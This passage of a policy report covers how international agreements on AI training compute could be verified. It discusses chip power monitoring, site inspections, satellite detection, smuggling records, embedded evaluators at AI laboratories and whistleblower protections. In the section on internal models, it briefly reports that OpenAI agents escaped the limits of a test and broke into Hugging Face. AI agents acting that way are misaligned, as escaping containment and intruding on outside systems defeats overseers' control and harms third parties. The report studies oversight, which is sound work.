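Other researchers measure the electricity a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and had software flag any readings that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

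This result is encouraging, but the test was small. The AI model was tiny by current standards, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. The method also needs an honest recording of the permitted work as a starting point. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the test's rate held, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A working system would have to combine signals from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

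Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expected the technical methods to remain possible to circumvent until researchers made substantial progress. Kimpson's experiment is part of that progress, but it is still far from a device that two rival governments would both accept.

### Visiting declared sites

Physical inspections could begin much sooner. Inspectors would count the chips in a data center, compare serial numbers with the declaration and install cameras to watch for removals. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective for checking location, though costly and intrusive.

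In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that the equipment works as well as read its labels.

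A cheaper option is to ask an owner to send in specific chips, picked at random, within 24 to 48 hours. Embassies could receive the chips and return them after a check. The calculation for 300 random checks applies here too, if staff can recognize a substitute. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls. Video inspections would also cost less than visits, but AI-generated video makes them easier to fake.

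None of these checks shows what the chips are calculating. Inspectors would need logs, sensors or access to the software to find out, and the operator would want managed access to protect its models and customers' data. Negotiators would also have to define "site" more carefully than they did for the visits to Russia's biological plants.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden capacity is the problem most likely to defeat an agreement as the threshold for forbidden runs falls. Finding unknown chips becomes fundamentally harder when the forbidden run is smaller, but watching known ones does not.

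Checking can start with satellite images, which show large data centers but not the chips inside them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what is visible at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts: large halls, electrical substations, rows of generators, cooling equipment and months of construction. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found differences between what companies announced and what was happening on the ground.

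Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliably detecting a site at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility a tenth that size has cooling equipment similar to that of hospitals and supermarkets, and one a hundredth that size fits into a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They say inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone were actively concealing them.

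A data center's steady demand for electricity is another clue. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Obtaining utility records also requires the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could prevent.

Supply records are harder for one government to control, because the buyer and seller each have a record of the sale. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's public data to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, though they located the facilities for only 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled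 chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Trade statistics can evidently reveal a large gap long before anyone knows where most of the chips went.

The remaining checks rely on people. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These need little new technology, but nobody can predict how well they will work, because that depends on how many people know about a hidden program and how loyal they are. Nuclear inspectors have depended heavily on such help. Baker found that they learned of secret facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

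### Would detection come in time?

Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied, they have "information, not a warning". How long they would have depends on the number of hidden chips and the threshold. With the chip described earlier, and 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of cooling and other equipment, the figures are roughly these:

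| Hidden chips | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

At a threshold of 10^26 operations, a cheating state must choose between a large site and a long run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish between two quarterly inspections, but satellite images could reveal the site during the months it took to build. A site with 10,000 chips would be close to the limit of what satellites can detect, but the run would take most of a year, and in that time someone might talk or an analyst might notice the missing chips.

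A limit of 10^24 FLOP would favor a cheating state, because a thousand chips could finish a training run of that size in a month, in a building that looks like any other. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with strict limits on training compute. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so some would be much easier to verify than others. Limits will also tend to fall as developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute.

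Inspectors who suspect a violation still have to get into the site. The Soviet Union used the time spent negotiating the 1991 visits to clean up its laboratories, and an AI developer could copy a finished model in far less time. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for demanding an inspection of a suspicious site, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

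### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley thinks better instruments could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure, and AI makes the exposure hard to limit. Successive reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, even limited data could reveal when a new model was due. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems could learn from the data its rival had stored.

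So the monitored government might offer less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to ask for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to that doubt and demand a stricter standard. A better monitor can therefore shrink the range of terms that both governments would accept. The size of the risk Daley describes depends on how much a monitoring system reveals beyond what it was built to check.

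One remedy is to limit the data to what is needed to judge compliance. A device might report only whether a data center had carried out an undeclared run above the threshold, and the inspected state could check what the device had collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls this "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but whether filtering would work for a whole system against a hostile state is "conjecture", according to Daley. Baker's first preparation requires something similar, so the optimistic case depends on a technique that nobody has shown to work at that scale. Even a perfect filter would not stop a rival's intelligence agencies from learning the same secrets in other ways.

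Daley also proposes joint technical tests before governments commit to treaty positions. As a precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban. Government agencies, laboratories and chip makers could test what a proposed system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test, and a panel trusted by both sides could publish the error rates while keeping sensitive methods secret. Opponents could still call those rates unacceptable, but they would find it harder to invent new technical doubts whenever an agreement was close.

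Two decades would be far too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately. Some technical groundwork has started. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how sensors, re-run calculations and cryptographic proofs could give outsiders trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access.

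## What AI laboratories can keep hidden from a count of chips

A complete count of AI chips would show who could train a powerful model, but not how capable the finished models are. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much to tell outsiders about those capabilities.

AI laboratories keep most of their secrets for ordinary reasons. They guard the files that make up a trained model against theft and their training methods against competitors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Concealment breaks an agreement only where there is a duty to disclose. The Soviet Union had promised not to develop biological weapons, but a company that keeps a new model to itself has usually made no comparable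 promise.

A treaty on training compute would require states to declare some ordinary company secrets, including the compute figures that Anthropic now withholds. Companies could therefore resist it even if they had no violation to hide.

Some cases are hard to classify. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that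 the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not hide a program here, but it expressed more certainty in public than it had in private.

### Models the public cannot use

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company's best model is sometimes unavailable to the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

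Internal models can do harm before anyone outside knows about them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually examined only the finished model, shortly before release. Tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

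These companies withheld their models from the public but did not deny having them, so none of these cases is an AI counterpart to Biopreparat. Some government or company could still be running an advanced program that outsiders have never heard of. The lack of a known case would be weak reassurance, as is Baker's clean record for nuclear verification, because nobody can count the programs that stayed hidden.

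### More ability from the same chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. GPT-5, for example, outperforms OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that it falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year.

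The spread in these estimates matters a great deal for an agreement. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that now needs 10^26 operations will need only 10^24 in about four years. If it falls sixtyfold, that will take just over one year. A thousand hidden chips would need eight years to do the 10^26 run today, but could train an equally good model in a month once the requirement has fallen to 10^24. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

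*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with roughly equal compute, within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level, and finds that capability at that level rises from year to year. A laboratory could therefore stay under a fixed compute threshold and still produce steadily stronger models.

But a small secret cluster may benefit less than these averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute in larger runs. If later innovations work the same way, the biggest savings will go to the laboratories with the most chips, which are the easiest to find. This evidence is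 partly extrapolated and predates models trained to reason at length.

Daley notes that a model can also gain new capabilities without a new training run by reasoning for longer. Working through many intermediate steps before answering takes extra compute each time someone uses the model, but adds nothing to the total for training. Compute accounting would still include these chip-hours, though an inspector might classify them as permitted use. The number of chips still limits how many copies of a model can run at once and how long each can reason.

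Laboratories also use their models to do research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From outside, chips running models that do research could look much like chips answering customers' questions.

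### Evaluators inside the laboratories

METR could make this estimate because Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied the company's own figures for test results, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

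In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team of six. The team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to team members as colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

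METR's assessment had begun two months before that announcement, and its report describes Anthropic's broader right to redact any non-public information. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the removed details could speed up other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, gave the same reason on 4 December for refusing to show the full report to a committee of the British House of Commons. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

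The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from Parliament. Nuclear inspectors have routinely seen material withheld from the public for decades, but unlike the committee, they have a treaty right to see it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, but these did not stop it from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A treaty gave the American inspectors at Votkinsk the right to stay,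 whereas METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

OpenAI gives outsiders less access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

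Critics told NPR that the program falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story carried by MPR News, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

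Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

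The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI are the most relevant to hidden capability. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which the public knows least about, but the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

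All four groups are also studying models and records that OpenAI has agreed to show them. In nuclear verification terms, they are visiting declared sites. None of their tasks is to establish that OpenAI has no other, stronger model.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Withholding such a summary would be concealment in the strict sense, because the law requires these developers to disclose it even if they never release the model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

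The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, requiring providers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, a category that would most likely include a secret state project.

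Both laws use compute to decide which models they cover, so better training methods will weaken them as they would a treaty threshold. Britain has relied on voluntary commitments. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In a House of Commons letter the same month, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a parliamentary committee chair asked the government whether such commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident.

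### Whistleblowers and defectors

Employees can reveal what evaluators and regulators never see. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing staff who work on safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to California's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or private safety groups.

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according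 to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The public accounts do not settle who is right, but other employees may well become more cautious either way.

Even so, these researchers were arguing with their former employer in public within days. Vladimir Pasechnik had to flee the Soviet Union before he could tell anyone who would act on what he knew about Biopreparat. AI staff can resign, join a competitor or talk to a reporter, and they mostly risk money and their careers. A large secret at a private laboratory in a democracy should therefore be harder to keep than the Soviet one was.

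A state project could remove much of that freedom. Security clearances would make it a crime to talk, and managers could divide the work so that few people understood the whole, as Biopreparat's did. The project might also need far fewer people than Biopreparat's 30,000, particularly if AI systems did much of the research. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, but say it is unclear how well either would work. Interviews, for instance, depend on how well the people involved can lie. An agreement would also need inside sources in every country that signed it, including those where speaking to a foreign inspector could lead to prison.

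### Imagined leads

Secrecy can also make a rival look stronger than it is. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. President Kennedy had already asked Congress for more missiles that spring. The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons helped make the case for war.

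The same mistake could easily be made with AI. A foreign government that reads METR's report on Anthropic learns that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but cannot examine most of the evidence. A year of work might now yield only 1.3 years of progress at the old rate, or it might yield three. A cautious planner would prepare for the higher figure and might speed up a national program, which the United States would then see as a reason to hurry. Chip counts could calm some of these fears by showing that a rival lacks the hardware for a large lead, but they could not rule out a lead that came from better methods.

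The Chinese and American governments have both shown some awareness of the problem. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). According to the American account, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of very advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan sees these as confidence-building measures, which can reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding. They include no verification, so neither government would have a way to check what the other reported.
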